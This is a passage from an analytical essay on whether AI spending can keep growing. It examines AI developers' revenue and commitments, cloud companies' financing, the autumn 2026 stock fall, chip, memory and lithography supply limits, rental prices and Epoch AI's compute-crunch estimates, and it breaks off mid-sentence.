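Anthropic's figures are firmer because it had to publish accounts before selling shares to the public in November 2026. Its revenue was $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone was $17 billion, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B* puts the run rate at about $71 billion at the end of September and $81 billion a month later.

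OpenAI has published no such accounts, so its numbers remain unconfirmed. Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* describes documents in which OpenAI told investors that its third-quarter revenue was $10 billion and its operating loss $10.9 billion. Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of September, according to Mills (2026) in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, which corrected earlier reports of $70 billion. An unnamed source quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* said the higher number counted gross revenue from partnerships to help investors compare OpenAI with Anthropic.

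The two run rates add up to about $131 billion, although they are a month apart and the companies calculate revenue differently. That is between a fifth and a third of what AI sellers would need to earn from one trillion-dollar year of purchases. Other companies sell AI too, so the real gap is smaller. (Cloud companies' revenue can't simply be added to the total, because some of it is the rent that OpenAI and Anthropic pay them.)

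The growth rate of revenue matters far more than the size of the gap. Both companies' revenue rose by nearly 50% from the second quarter to the third. At 47% a quarter, $131 billion would become $410 billion in three quarters and $610 billion in four. At 20% a quarter, reaching $410 billion would take about a year and a half and reaching $610 billion just over two years, and by then another trillion dollars' worth of equipment would need customers.

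Anthropic's growth had already slowed sharply, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. But the $5.4 billion increase in quarterly revenue was close to its largest ever, and a company that more than doubles its revenue in one quarter can hardly be expected to do so again. The October run rate shows no further slowing, since a rise from $71 billion to $81 billion in a month is slightly faster than 47% a quarter.

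### How the cloud companies pay

The cloud companies still pay for most new data centres with profits from their older businesses, which lets them build before AI has earned back the cost. They now have little cash to spare. Over the 12 months to September, the four companies' combined free cash flow, the cash left after capital expenditure, fell to $62 billion from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta.

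Demand for cloud services looks strong. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled in a year and that revenue from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, grew by 48%. Microsoft's finance chief said that demand still exceeded supply, and the company lowered its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion only because suppliers were delivering capacity late. Amazon expects AWS to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. But AWS's capital expenditure doubled over the year, so investment is growing much faster than the sales Amazon expects it to support.

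The older businesses are weaker than the cloud units. Google Search's growth slowed to 12% from 19% at the start of the year, and some investors fear that AI is taking away searches. Amazon's advertising revenue also missed expectations. If AI damages a company's most profitable product, it reduces the money available for AI chips even while AI sales rise.

LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports a Bank of America estimate that the largest cloud companies could spend as much as $1.16 trillion in 2027, leaving them $163 billion short of cash. This implies that their operations would generate about $1 trillion in cash. They could therefore keep spending near $1 trillion a year for years without borrowing, if their shareholders went without dividends and buybacks.

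Continued growth in that spending is much harder to pay for. The rise from $730 billion to $1 trillion is 37%, and two more rises of that size would take spending to $1.37 trillion in 2028 and nearly $1.9 trillion in 2029. If cash from operations stayed flat at $1 trillion, the companies would need to find $370 billion elsewhere in 2028 and $880 billion in 2029. If it grew by 20% a year, they would need $170 billion and $440 billion. Five large technology companies issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, and Goldman Sachs expects another $400 billion of borrowing in 2027. The 2028 gap looks manageable in either case, but the 2029 gap looks manageable only if cash from operations keeps growing.

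The spending would not stop at once even if AI revenue did. Alphabet alone had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September, plus $152 billion of leases that had not yet begun and other obligations.

### The autumn fall in AI shares

The technology-heavy Nasdaq index reached a record on 6 October 2026 and then fell for much of the next seven weeks. Alphabet lost almost 13% on 29 October, its worst day ever, after its revenue and earnings missed forecasts. On 5 November, after the Democratic Party's victory in the American midterm elections, chip shares dropped by as much as 11.2%, according to The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). Investors feared new limits on data centres. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that construction pauses could put at risk around 30% of the capacity expected in the United States in 2028.

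CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* reports that by 25 November the main index of chip shares was more than 43% below its June record. Anthropic had listed at $83 a share the week before and was trading 11% below that price.

AI stocks fell partly for reasons unrelated to demand for AI, including the elections, proposed tariffs, rising inflation and higher interest rates. Dell's shares fell after it raised its sales forecast for the third time that year. But debt was one of investors' main worries, and lenders distinguished clearly between borrowers. Bonds of CoreWeave, one of the smaller firms that rent out AI chips (often called neoclouds), yielded almost 18%. The cost of insuring debt against default reached record levels for Oracle, SpaceX and even Alphabet, according to Business Standard's *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout*.

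A lower share price affects chip purchases mainly when a company needs to sell shares. If the price falls by 40%, the company must sell two thirds more shares to raise the same sum. This mattered that autumn because Meta was raising nearly $100 billion for its AI work by selling shares and similar securities. Even so, The Standard's *Has AI's honeymoon ended on Wall Street?* reports that Anthropic's listing raised $91 billion on 19 November, while share prices were falling. Investors had become much choosier by then, but they were still funding more compute.

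### How a stall would begin and spread

Revenue could flatten even as AI usage grows. If prices fall by half in a year, usage has to double to keep revenue level and quadruple for revenue to double.

AI companies are already competing on price, though the effect on Anthropic's revenue growth was small. Price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off that growth between the second and third quarters. Without them, revenue would have grown by about 52% instead of 47%. OpenAI has cut prices to win business customers, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) describes an OpenAI model for high-volume office work that is half the price of two of the company's other models.

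Open-weight models could push prices down further. Anyone can download them, so any company with chips can run them and sell the output. That company doesn't have to recover the cost of training, so it can charge little more than the cost of the compute. A leading developer can then charge a premium only for what open-weight models cannot yet do, and has to keep improving its own models to preserve that advantage.

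Cheaper tokens do not necessarily make work cheaper. A customer pays for a finished task, and its cost is

cost per finished task = (price per token × tokens per attempt + cost of checking) / share of attempts that succeed

Suppose an attempt uses a million tokens at $10 per million, a person spends $5 worth of time checking it, and half the attempts succeed. Each finished task costs $30. Then the price per token halves, but a newer agent uses four million tokens per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time. Each finished task now costs $31.25. The customer has saved nothing, although the newer agent may be able to do tasks that the older one couldn't.

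In this example, the seller's income per finished task rises from $20 to $25, so longer attempts can protect revenue from falling prices for a while. But each finished task also needs 2.5 times as many tokens. Most of the extra income is spent on compute unless the seller's cost per token falls at least as fast as the price. Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that its AI agents need more compute than its other products.

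Anthropic's spending on compute rose from 48% to 58% of its revenue in one quarter. The company blames capacity rented at short notice, which costs much more than its long-term contracts. In Periodista Digital's report, Pedro Santa Cruz, who represents a broker in Spain, suggests checking whether this share falls once the cheaper long-term capacity arrives. If it doesn't, falling prices are offsetting the savings.

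If AI revenue disappoints, lenders can turn a slowdown in chip purchases into a halt by charging more interest. On a five-year loan for chips, every $100 borrowed costs $23.70 a year at 6% interest and $32 at 18%, the yield on CoreWeave's bonds. At the higher rate, the chips must bring in 35% more each year to repay the loan. A neocloud that can't charge its customers that much more has to stop buying, leaving expansion to companies with other income.

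Elon Musk claims that debt markets have almost entirely closed to companies without substantial revenue from outside AI data centres, according to Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Warns Of AI Shakeout*. He has an interest in saying so, since his company SpaceX competes with the neoclouds and has just borrowed $40 billion for chips. But the CoreWeave yield is consistent with his claim.

The financing is more fragile because the companies that sell chips and cloud services also fund their customers. *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, in Hindustan Times, reports that Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and Google about $23 billion. Anthropic has in turn committed to pay Amazon at least $110 billion and Google at least $114.5 billion for compute, even if it doesn't use it. Nvidia put $3 billion into Meta's share sale. The European Central Bank has warned that such circular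 links make AI debt harder to understand.

When a chip supplier lends money to a developer, the developer can spend it on the supplier's chips, which adds to the supplier's sales even though no outside buyer has paid for anything. This makes demand look stronger than it is. It also concentrates the losses: if the developer stopped paying, the supplier would lose a large customer and the value of its investment, and would owe the developer's lenders whatever it had promised them, all in the same quarter. Other developers would probably be cutting orders too, so any chips repossessed from the developer would sell for less.

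Anthropic's customers paid it $17 billion in the third quarter, which nearly covered its operating expenses of $17.5 billion, including $2 billion of non-cash charges. Suppliers' money is therefore helping to fund future capacity rather than making up for a lack of customers. OpenAI is more exposed because its costs were roughly twice its revenue.

### Doubling revenue and flat revenue

Anthropic has disclosed about $901 billion of spending commitments, mostly for compute and infrastructure. Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. If the $451.6 billion includes the $70.7 billion, payments after those 12 months average about $117 billion a year through 2030.

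Suppose Anthropic keeps spending 58% of its revenue on compute. In one case, revenue doubles every year from the October run rate of $81 billion, which is far slower than its recent growth. In the other, revenue stays at $81 billion.

| Year to end of September | Commitments due | Available for compute if revenue doubles yearly | Available if revenue stays flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $71 billion | $68 billion | $47 billion |
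| 2028 | $117 billion | $136 billion | $47 billion |
| 2029 | $117 billion | $271 billion | $47 billion |
| 2030 | $117 billion | $542 billion | $47 billion |
| Total | $422 billion | $1,017 billion | $188 billion |

If Anthropic's revenue doubles each year, it can cover the company's commitments almost from the start, with nearly $600 billion left over for new contracts. On the assumptions used earlier, a gigawatt with five-year chips costs about $12 billion a year to own and run, so revenue in the final year would pay for about 46 gigawatts.

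But by the third year, Anthropic alone would be earning $467 billion. That is about the top of the range estimated earlier for automating the world's software work, a market Anthropic would have to share with its rivals. Revenue can follow this path only if AI also takes over a great deal of other paid work.

With flat revenue, sales would pay for about four gigawatts, and commitments over the four years would exceed the money available from sales by $234 billion. Anthropic had $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. The $91 billion from the share sale would bring that to about $238 billion, just enough to keep paying until the autumn of 2030. If the $70.7 billion comes on top of the $451.6 billion, the money would run out about nine months earlier. In either case, more than $400 billion of commitments would remain, and Anthropic couldn't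 order anything new.

Flat revenue would take a long time to reduce the compute that Anthropic uses. In the third quarter it was spending on compute at a rate of about $39 billion a year, and its existing contracts would roughly triple that even if sales never rose again. Investors and lenders would probably force a change much sooner, and suppliers might renegotiate a contract rather than see a customer default. Still, orders for chips due several years later would be cut first.

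A smaller revenue shortfall can do more damage if a company has ordered too much compute in advance. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said early in 2026 that if revenue grew fivefold in a year instead of tenfold, "then you go bankrupt". A company that ordered enough compute for tenfold growth, and planned to spend 58% of revenue on it, would owe 116% of revenue if growth were only fivefold.

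### The evidence from lenders

Epoch AI uses the same company, Anthropic, to argue that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit. In November 2025, Anthropic announced a plan to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, when its revenue run rate was less than $9 billion. By August 2026, Epoch AI could identify nearly $50 billion of debt financing the project. Lenders arranged much of that debt before Anthropic's revenue grew rapidly, so the project is a good test of whether they will lend against expected growth.

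A company set up for the purpose, rather than Anthropic itself, borrows the money in about 16 stages, buys Google's chips as they become available, and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the debt. Broadcom supports the deal because it earns more when such systems sell. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the chips, and it then makes up most of what the protected lenders are still owed, up to a reported $29 billion.

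Broadcom's promise covers $30 billion of the $34.5 billion. The lenders of the other $4.5 billion have no such protection and are repaid last. They charge 8.5%, compared with 5.75% on the largest protected part. Epoch AI considers the unprotected loan important because it shows that some investors would accept the risk of Anthropic failing. The 2.75-point difference is the most that Broadcom's support could be worth to lenders, since part of it compensates the unprotected lenders for being repaid last.

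The buildings are financed through a similar arrangement. Developers at five sites borrowed $15.2 billion to build data centres for Fluidstack, which leases the space and supplies it to Anthropic. Google has agreed to cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack fails to pay its rent. Most of the loan money comes from institutions such as insurers and private-credit funds, which want predictable payments.

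Events since August support Epoch AI's conclusion for the strongest companies. Broadcom announced another deal worth $63 billion on the day Anthropic published its prospectus. Banks were also preparing a $60 billion financing package for chips that would benefit Anthropic and others. Anthropic's share sale then raised more than the original project cost.

The argument is weaker over a longer period. Broadcom and its partners want to support more than 20 gigawatts by 2028, which at $45 billion per gigawatt would cost about $900 billion, or 18 times the debt that Epoch AI examined. Much of that would again depend on promises from suppliers. Alphabet's debt became more expensive to insure in November, and Broadcom's shares fell 41% below their peak for the year. A supplier's guarantee is worth least when AI companies in general are in trouble, because the supplier's own sales would be falling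 too.

Epoch AI limits its claim to the near term and assumes that the developers' revenue keeps growing. On that reading, the claim doesn't conflict with the plateau argument. Lenders have been willing to lend several years ahead of sales, which can delay a funding limit but can't remove it if the sales never come.

### Profit from doing less research

Another reply is that a developer's losses are partly a choice. Much of its spending goes to developing the next model rather than serving today's customers, so it can become profitable by spending less on research.

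OpenAI could become profitable without making cuts if its revenue kept rising. Its third-quarter costs were about $21 billion, against revenue of $10 billion. If costs stayed the same and revenue grew by 50% in each of the next two quarters, revenue would reach $22.5 billion. If revenue stayed flat, OpenAI would have to cut about 52% of its costs to break even, which would probably mean giving up most of its research. Anthropic is much closer to supporting itself. Excluding stock-based pay and the charges for matching employees' donations, it made a 15% operating margin in the third quarter while still developing new models.

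Developers could save money by training fewer and smaller models, which eases the fear that AI companies will collapse. But this does little to rebut the plateau argument, because their models would also improve more slowly. The industry could become quite profitable while progress levels off.

Competition makes it difficult for any one company to cut research. A developer that did so alone would soon be selling an inferior model, and customers could move to a rival. If all the leading developers cut back together, perhaps because investors demanded it, none would fall behind the others, but open-weight models would have time to catch up. Prices would then drop towards the cost of compute, shrinking the profits the cuts were meant to protect.

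Even a wave of bankruptcies would leave most of the chips in use. If chips last five years, a trillion dollars of equipment needs $260 billion a year, of which power and operation account for only about $50 billion. An owner who has already paid for the equipment, or bought it cheaply from a failed company, can therefore keep it running even if compute sells for about a fifth of its original price. Santa Cruz compares AI companies' fixed commitments with the debts of American railways, a quarter of which, by mileage, went into receivership after the panic of 1893. Researchers would welcome the cheap compute, but new chips would have to compete with it, and few investors would pay for another generation until the surplus was gone.

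## How many AI chips can be made

Even a developer with unlimited money would have to wait for its chips. Epoch AI estimates that factories make an AI chip's logic, the part that does the calculation, about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, and join it to memory about eight weeks before shipping. Expanding those factories takes years, so the number of chips available in 2028 depends largely on what a few suppliers decided to build by 2026.

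The table lists the stages of chip production in order. The shares are Epoch AI's estimates for the four largest American designers of AI chips: Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon.

| Stage | What it does | Main suppliers | AI's share of world output, 2025 | What limits expansion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic wafers | Do the calculation | TSMC (about 90%) | 11–12% | New factories, lithography machines |
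| High-bandwidth memory (HBM) | Stores data and feeds it to the logic | SK hynix, Samsung, Micron | Over 90% | Clean-room space, difficult processes |
| Advanced packaging | Joins logic and memory | TSMC | 80% to over 90% | Packaging lines |
| Servers | Connect dozens of chips | Contract manufacturers | No comparable estimate | Memory, processors, networking parts |
| Powered data centres | Supply electricity and cooling | Cloud companies, specialist builders | No comparable estimate | Grid connections, turbines, permits |

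### Packaging, then memory

An AI chip's logic starts as a disc of silicon called a wafer. A chip factory, or fab, prints circuits on the wafer and cuts it into rectangular dies. Advanced packaging then sets the dies beside stacks of memory on a thin layer of silicon wiring that connects them with short, dense links. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC calls its version CoWoS. A shortage at any one stage limits how many chips can be finished.

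The stage that most limits chip production has already changed once, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). In late 2024 and early 2025 it was packaging, because the four designers were using nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output. By the midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges, TSMC's CoWoS capacity grew from 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 37,500 a year later (2.6-fold) and 70,000 at the end of 2025 (1.9-fold). Packaging is still in short supply, though. NOWnews' *台積電法說會重點一次看* (2026) reports that TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in October 2026 that the company still struggled to meet demand in full, despite large expansions every year.

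Memory became the tightest stage of chip production during 2025. The four designers used nearly all the world's HBM in the second half of the year, partly because newer chips carry much more of it. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the H200. American export controls had cut off Chinese buyers at the end of 2024, which freed some supply, but that could happen only once. By the end of 2025, HBM made up about two thirds of the cost of AI chip components, up from half at the start of 2024.

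SK hynix, the South Korean company that makes nearly half the world's HBM, has orders for twice as much as it can deliver, according to Mediafax's *Cererea pentru cipurile AI este de două ori mai mare decât oferta* (2026). Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (2026) reports that its output is effectively sold out through 2029. SK hynix (2026) expects the memory shortage to last through 2030. The company benefits if customers believe such forecasts, but 14 large customers have signed long-term contracts that already cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. The research firm TrendForce, which doesn't sell memory, expects supply to stay tight through 2027, according to The New Indian Express' *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs*.

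Lennart Heim, an AI policy researcher who co-founded Epoch AI, says in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* that the response is slow because memory makers have run out of clean-room space and the few companies that can build new fabs for them have no free capacity. Money is a smaller problem, since SK hynix had an operating margin of 80% in the third quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI cites reports that customers had offered to pay for its new production lines and the machines inside them.

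### Why the early growth was easier

Advanced logic was much less of a constraint in 2024 and 2025 because AI used so little of it. Epoch AI puts the supply available for 2025's chips at 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers, most of which became chips for phones, personal computers and networking equipment. AI chip designers could outbid those customers and get more wafers without anyone building a new fab. They could double their 12% share three times before taking nearly all the wafers.

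HBM had no such reserve by the end of 2025. AI already took almost all of it, so making more AI chips required making more HBM. Memory makers are switching production to HBM from ordinary DRAM, the working memory in phones and computers. Heim expects this to make smartphones more expensive. Once memory makers have diverted as much production as they can from ordinary customers, the supply of memory for AI will grow only as fast as new factories are built.

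Epoch AI's share estimates stop at the end of 2025, and TSMC's later accounts suggest that AI has fewer logic wafers left to take from other products than a 12% share implies. In the third quarter of 2026, high-performance computing, a category that includes AI chips, brought in 68% of TSMC's revenue and smartphones 21%, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. If AI chips replaced all of TSMC's smartphone revenue, high-performance computing revenue would grow by only 31%. AI chips can also displace some other products within that category, such as processors for personal computers. But AI data centres need their own processors and networking chips, which come from the same advanced fabs, and Wei says that demand for both is rising.

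The next increase in logic chip production therefore has to come from new fabs. TSMC is trying to build and equip about 20 at once, up from the usual four or five, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns*. NOWnews reports that new fabs for TSMC's 3-nanometre process, which the newest AI chips use, will start production in Tainan, Taiwan, in the first half of 2027 and the first half of 2028. It also reports that a second fab in Arizona will start in the third quarter of 2027 and a second one in Japan in 2028. TSMC is also converting older 5-nanometre equipment to 3-nanometre work, but this moves capacity from one product to another and adds little to the total.

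Heim says a fab has to be about 80% full to pay for itself, so TSMC can't build for customers who may never arrive. In October the company raised its forecast of 2026 sales growth to 44% but left its capital expenditure at $60 billion to $64 billion, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). Goldman Sachs and UBS expect capital expenditure of $85 billion to $90 billion in 2027.

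### The machines that print the chips

Every advanced fab, for logic or memory, needs lithography machines that print patterns with extreme ultraviolet light (EUV). Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes these machines, and each costs about $200 million.

| Year | Standard EUV machines | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | About 44 | Sold |
| 2026 | About 65 | Expected; 17 sold in the third quarter |
| 2027 | About 85 | Planned, with orders for nearly all |
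| 2028 | About 110, perhaps a dozen more | Under study |

The 2025 figure is derived from Jacobs (2026), who reports in *ASML plans to build at least 60 EUV machines this year* that 60 machines would be 36% more than ASML sold in 2025. ASML (2026) gave the 2026 figure in July, when it also said it planned a 30% increase for 2027 and possibly another 30% for 2028. The third-quarter sales reported in Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026) are consistent with about 65 machines for the year.

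Earlier plans are a reason not to take the later rows for granted. In 2022, ASML planned to have capacity for 90 EUV machines a year by 2025 or 2026, according to Evertiq's *ASLM plans to adjust capacity to meet future demand*. The gap between 90 and 65 may reflect too few orders from chipmakers rather than a limit on what ASML could build. Demand is firmer now. ASML requires down payments that its finance chief calls "enough to hurt" if a customer cancels, according to Khaleej Times' *ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand* (2026).

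ASML now admits that it will fall short of demand in both 2027 and 2028. After meeting its finance chief, JPMorgan analysts concluded that the limit is how fast ASML can assemble its EUV machines (Sterling reports their note in *ASML examining ways it can make more than 110 EUV tools*). The production increases planned so far fit into existing buildings, and the first phase of a new site won't open until 2029. Higher prices could do little to speed this up. At $200 million each, 110 machines cost $22 billion, about 2% of what the largest cloud companies may invest in 2027.

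However, TSMC said in July that it did not expect a shortage of equipment to constrain its plans. Both companies could be right if ASML meets its largest customer's needs while others, such as memory makers or Elon Musk's proposed Terafab, wait. In that case, the shortage of lithography machines would affect AI mainly by limiting the supply of memory.

Chip output depends on all the machines in use, most of which are already installed, so it doesn't grow at the same rate as machine sales. If 300 machines were running at the end of 2025, a number assumed here for illustration, adding 65 in 2026 would raise capacity by 22%. The machines due in 2027 are faster models, so they would add more capacity than the 30% increase in their number implies. ASML's finance chief calculated that they would add about 45% more wafer capacity than the 2026 machines, according to Benzinga's *ASML Holding Q2 2026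 Earnings Call* (2026). Total capacity would then grow by 26% in 2027 and, if ASML ships another 30% more of the same models, by 27% in 2028. Starting from 250 machines would give growth of 26% to 30% a year.

ASML has raised the speed of its current EUV model from 220 to 230 wafers an hour, expects to reach 330 by 2031, and sells upgrades for machines already in fabs. But each new generation of chip needs more EUV printing, so the number of wafers a machine can finish rises less than its hourly speed.

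### What happens when AI's share stops rising

The compute in each year's new AI chips grows by

growth in compute made = growth in wafers × growth in compute per wafer × growth in AI's share of wafers

The lithography figures allow wafer output to grow roughly 1.25-fold a year, and the commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* used 1.35-fold for compute per wafer. If AI's share also doubles every year, the combined growth is 1.25 × 1.35 × 2, or about 3.4-fold a year, which matches Epoch AI's estimate of how fast world AI compute has been growing. The table starts from AI's 12% share in 2025 and caps it at 80%.

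| Year | AI's share of wafers | Compute made (2025 = 1) | Growth on the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 12% | 1 | |
| 2026 | 24% | 3.4 | 3.4-fold |
| 2027 | 48% | 11 | 3.4-fold |
| 2028 | 80% | 32 | 2.8-fold |
| 2029 | 80% | 54 | 1.7-fold |
| 2030 | 80% | 91 | 1.7-fold |

Growth halves within two years even though no factories close and no customers leave. If the share could keep doubling, output in 2030 would be about 440 times that of 2025, nearly five times the figure in the table.

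The exact ceiling on AI's share has little effect on the timing, because a share that doubles every year goes from 50% to 80% in only eight months. Faster construction matters more. If wafer output grew by 45% a year, compute would still double every year after the share stopped rising, but nothing in ASML's plans suggests that output can grow that fast for long.

Growth in the total stock of working chips slows later than growth in yearly production, because each year's chips add to those of earlier years. If production had also grown 3.4-fold a year before 2025, and nobody retired old chips, the stock would still grow 2.1-fold in 2029.

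Memory supply could slow growth earlier than the table implies. A rack of 72 Nvidia GB300 chips has 1.5 times the memory and 1.5 times the peak low-precision speed of the GB200 version. If memory and compute keep rising in proportion, output of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would have to more than triple every year to support the first two years of growth. HBM sales roughly doubled in 2025, from $18 billion to $35 billion, and higher prices may explain part of that increase.

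### Power and permission to build

AI chips also need electricity. If the four largest cloud companies put all their 2026 investment into AI, it would pay for 16 gigawatts at the cost per gigawatt of Anthropic's project, about the output of 16 large nuclear reactors. Makers of gas turbines are in the same position as TSMC. Heim says their industry had been flat for a decade before AI companies asked for several times its output. In Broadband Breakfast's *AI Compute Shortage Challenges ‘Bubble’ Narrative* (2026), Vlad Galabov of the research firm Omdia also lists power and grid connections as bottlenecks, along with memory and chip factories.

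聯合新聞網's *台積電法說會／全年美元營收估增44%* (2026) reports that TSMC sent teams to the United States to inspect data-centre construction and power supply, and that Wei described the cloud companies as ready. TSMC would lose a lot of money if it built fabs for chips that could not be powered, so this is some evidence that power was not the tightest limit in late 2026, though Wei also had investors to reassure.

Local opposition is harder to forecast. After the midterm elections, UBS warned that about 30% of the American capacity expected in 2028 was at risk. Even if the whole world lost that share of its AI capacity for the year, progress would be set back by about three and a half months if compute grows 3.4-fold a year, or eight months if it grows 1.7-fold. Much of the work could also move to other states or countries. A lasting ban across many places would do far more damage than a single year of pauses.

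### Telling a shortage of chips from a shortage of customers

The hourly price of renting a chip helps show whether supply or revenue is holding back growth. Renters bid up the price when chips are short, and AI companies ration use. If revenue is weak instead, owners cut their prices or leave chips idle.

| What happens | Limit it points to |
|---|---|
| Rental prices rise although more chips are arriving | Chip supply |
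| AI companies cap usage or drop products to save compute | Chip supply |
| Rental prices fall and powered chips sit idle | Revenue |
| Chips wait in storage while rental prices stay high | Power or buildings |
| Rental prices stay high but chip owners can't borrow | Finance |

A falling price for old chips doesn't by itself show weak demand, because old chips should get cheaper every year as newer ones do more for the same money. Prices can also understate a shortage. Heim observes that AI companies have preferred to limit their subscribers' use instead of charging more, so part of the shortage shows up as waiting and refused requests.

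The signal from rental prices can also reverse within months. *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse* (Crosley, 2025), a seller's blog post from December 2025, reported that the rental price of an H100 had fallen from $8 an hour to about $3 as more than 300 providers entered the market. The investor Tunguz (2026) found that the extra cost of renting Nvidia's newer B200 instead of an H200 had shrunk to $0.28 by November 2025 as new supply arrived, then recovered to $1.80. Anyone applying the test that winter would have concluded that supply had caught up, and would have been wrong by spring. Rental prices indicate the current limit, which may have changed by the time a fab ordered today opens.

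### Epoch AI's estimate of a compute crunch

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026) compared supply and demand directly. To estimate how many tokens per second the world's chips could produce for users, Epoch AI considered a scenario in which all of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips ran one model, the open-weight Kimi K2.6 with a trillion parameters. There were about 3.4 million of these chips at the end of 2025, making up roughly 40% of world AI compute.

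A chip serving users has to do arithmetic and to move data in and out of memory. It can do both at once, so the slower job sets the pace:

time for a batch of requests = the longer of (computing time, data-moving time)

When B users share a rack of 72 GB200 chips, each with a request of 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, computing takes 1.5 × B milliseconds and moving data takes 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds. With few users, the rack spends most of its time loading the model from memory, and an extra user adds only 0.5 milliseconds. The two times are equal at about 869 users, when the rack produces 869,000 tokens in 1.3 seconds, or about 670,000 a second. Beyond that, adding users makes each of them wait longer without increasing the rack's output per second.

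Epoch AI also allowed for a small helper model that drafts tokens in advance. Real systems are slower than the formulas predicted, so it then calibrated them against 111 measured runs of a nearly identical model. Together, these changes lowered the estimate to about 400,000 tokens per second per rack. The total for all the chips was 20 billion output tokens per second for requests of this length, 6 billion with 25,000 input tokens, and 500 million with 128,000. This supply was growing about 3.4-fold a year.

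Demand is much harder to measure, so Epoch AI used several indirect measures. Google was processing 1.2 billion tokens a second, mostly input, and the research group Exponential View put the total for all providers at about 5 billion. Both counts were growing about tenfold a year. Epoch AI also estimated that if every software engineer who used AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple, they would use 200 million to 4 billion output tokens per second. The world therefore had more than enough capacity for ordinary chat, but coding agents with very long inputs could have exhausted it.

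The growth rates of chip supply and demand matter more than their current levels. If demand grows tenfold a year and supply grows 3.4-fold, the ratio of demand to supply nearly triples every year. Even if supply starts at five times demand, demand catches up in 18 months.

The tenfold figure is for tokens, however, and the compute needed to produce each token is falling. If the average token needed a third as much compute each year as the year before, tenfold growth in tokens would require only 3.3 times the compute, and supply would keep up. Epoch AI acknowledges that its comparison leaves out these efficiency gains and that nobody outside the companies knows how large the models producing the tokens are. But longer inputs increase the compute needed per token, and by Epoch AI's figures, going from 8,000 tokens of input to 128,000 cuts the world's capacity by a factor of 40.

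The supply estimate also leaves out 60% of the world's chips, which makes supply look too small. But it counts all the others as serving customers, which makes supply look too large, because AI companies use most of their compute for research and development.

### Rental prices since the spring

The shortage was already visible when Epoch AI published. The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub changed their limits or pricing between January and April to control heavy use. OpenAI announced the end of Sora, its video generator, partly to free compute for coding. Traffic through OpenAI's API rose from 6 billion tokens a minute in October 2025 to 15 billion at the end of March, equivalent to six- to ninefold growth a year. Over the two months to April, the price of renting one of Nvidia's latest chips rose 48%, to $4.08 an hour.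 The price of one-year contracts for the older H100 had also risen 40%, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*.

Rental prices kept rising through the autumn. By late October, renting an H200 cost 160% more than in January, a B200 120% more and an H100 35% more, according to *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* (Asianet Newsable), which reports figures from the data firm Ornn published by the investor Andreessen Horowitz. Even the six-year-old A100 had become more expensive to rent. The neocloud Nebius raised its hourly rates for four kinds of Nvidia chip by 17% to 21% from 1 October, according to *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%* (Scott, 2026).

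The size of the rise depends on the measure. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) found that the median advertised H100 price in mid-October was $3.53 an hour, 29% above the transaction price. Comparing advertised prices from spring with transaction prices from autumn, or the reverse, could show a slump or a boom that never happened. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (2026), which tracks posted prices from 75 providers, shows the median for the newest group of chips rising from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, while the median for the group that includes the H100 rose only from $1.35 to $1.60. The mix of chips on offer changed over that time, so part of the increase for the newest group may reflect better chips.

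In the autumn of 2026, all of these measures still pointed to a chip shortage, and the rising value of old chips was especially hard to explain any other way. The shortage was limiting how much AI people could use, and the cost of borrowing was starting to keep some companies from ordering more chips.

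## How fast the leading developers' compute can keep growing

The data centres that OpenAI uses had about 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts those figures into computing power and estimates a 17-fold increase in two years, to the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s. How long such growth can last depends on both money and chips, because two equations describe it:

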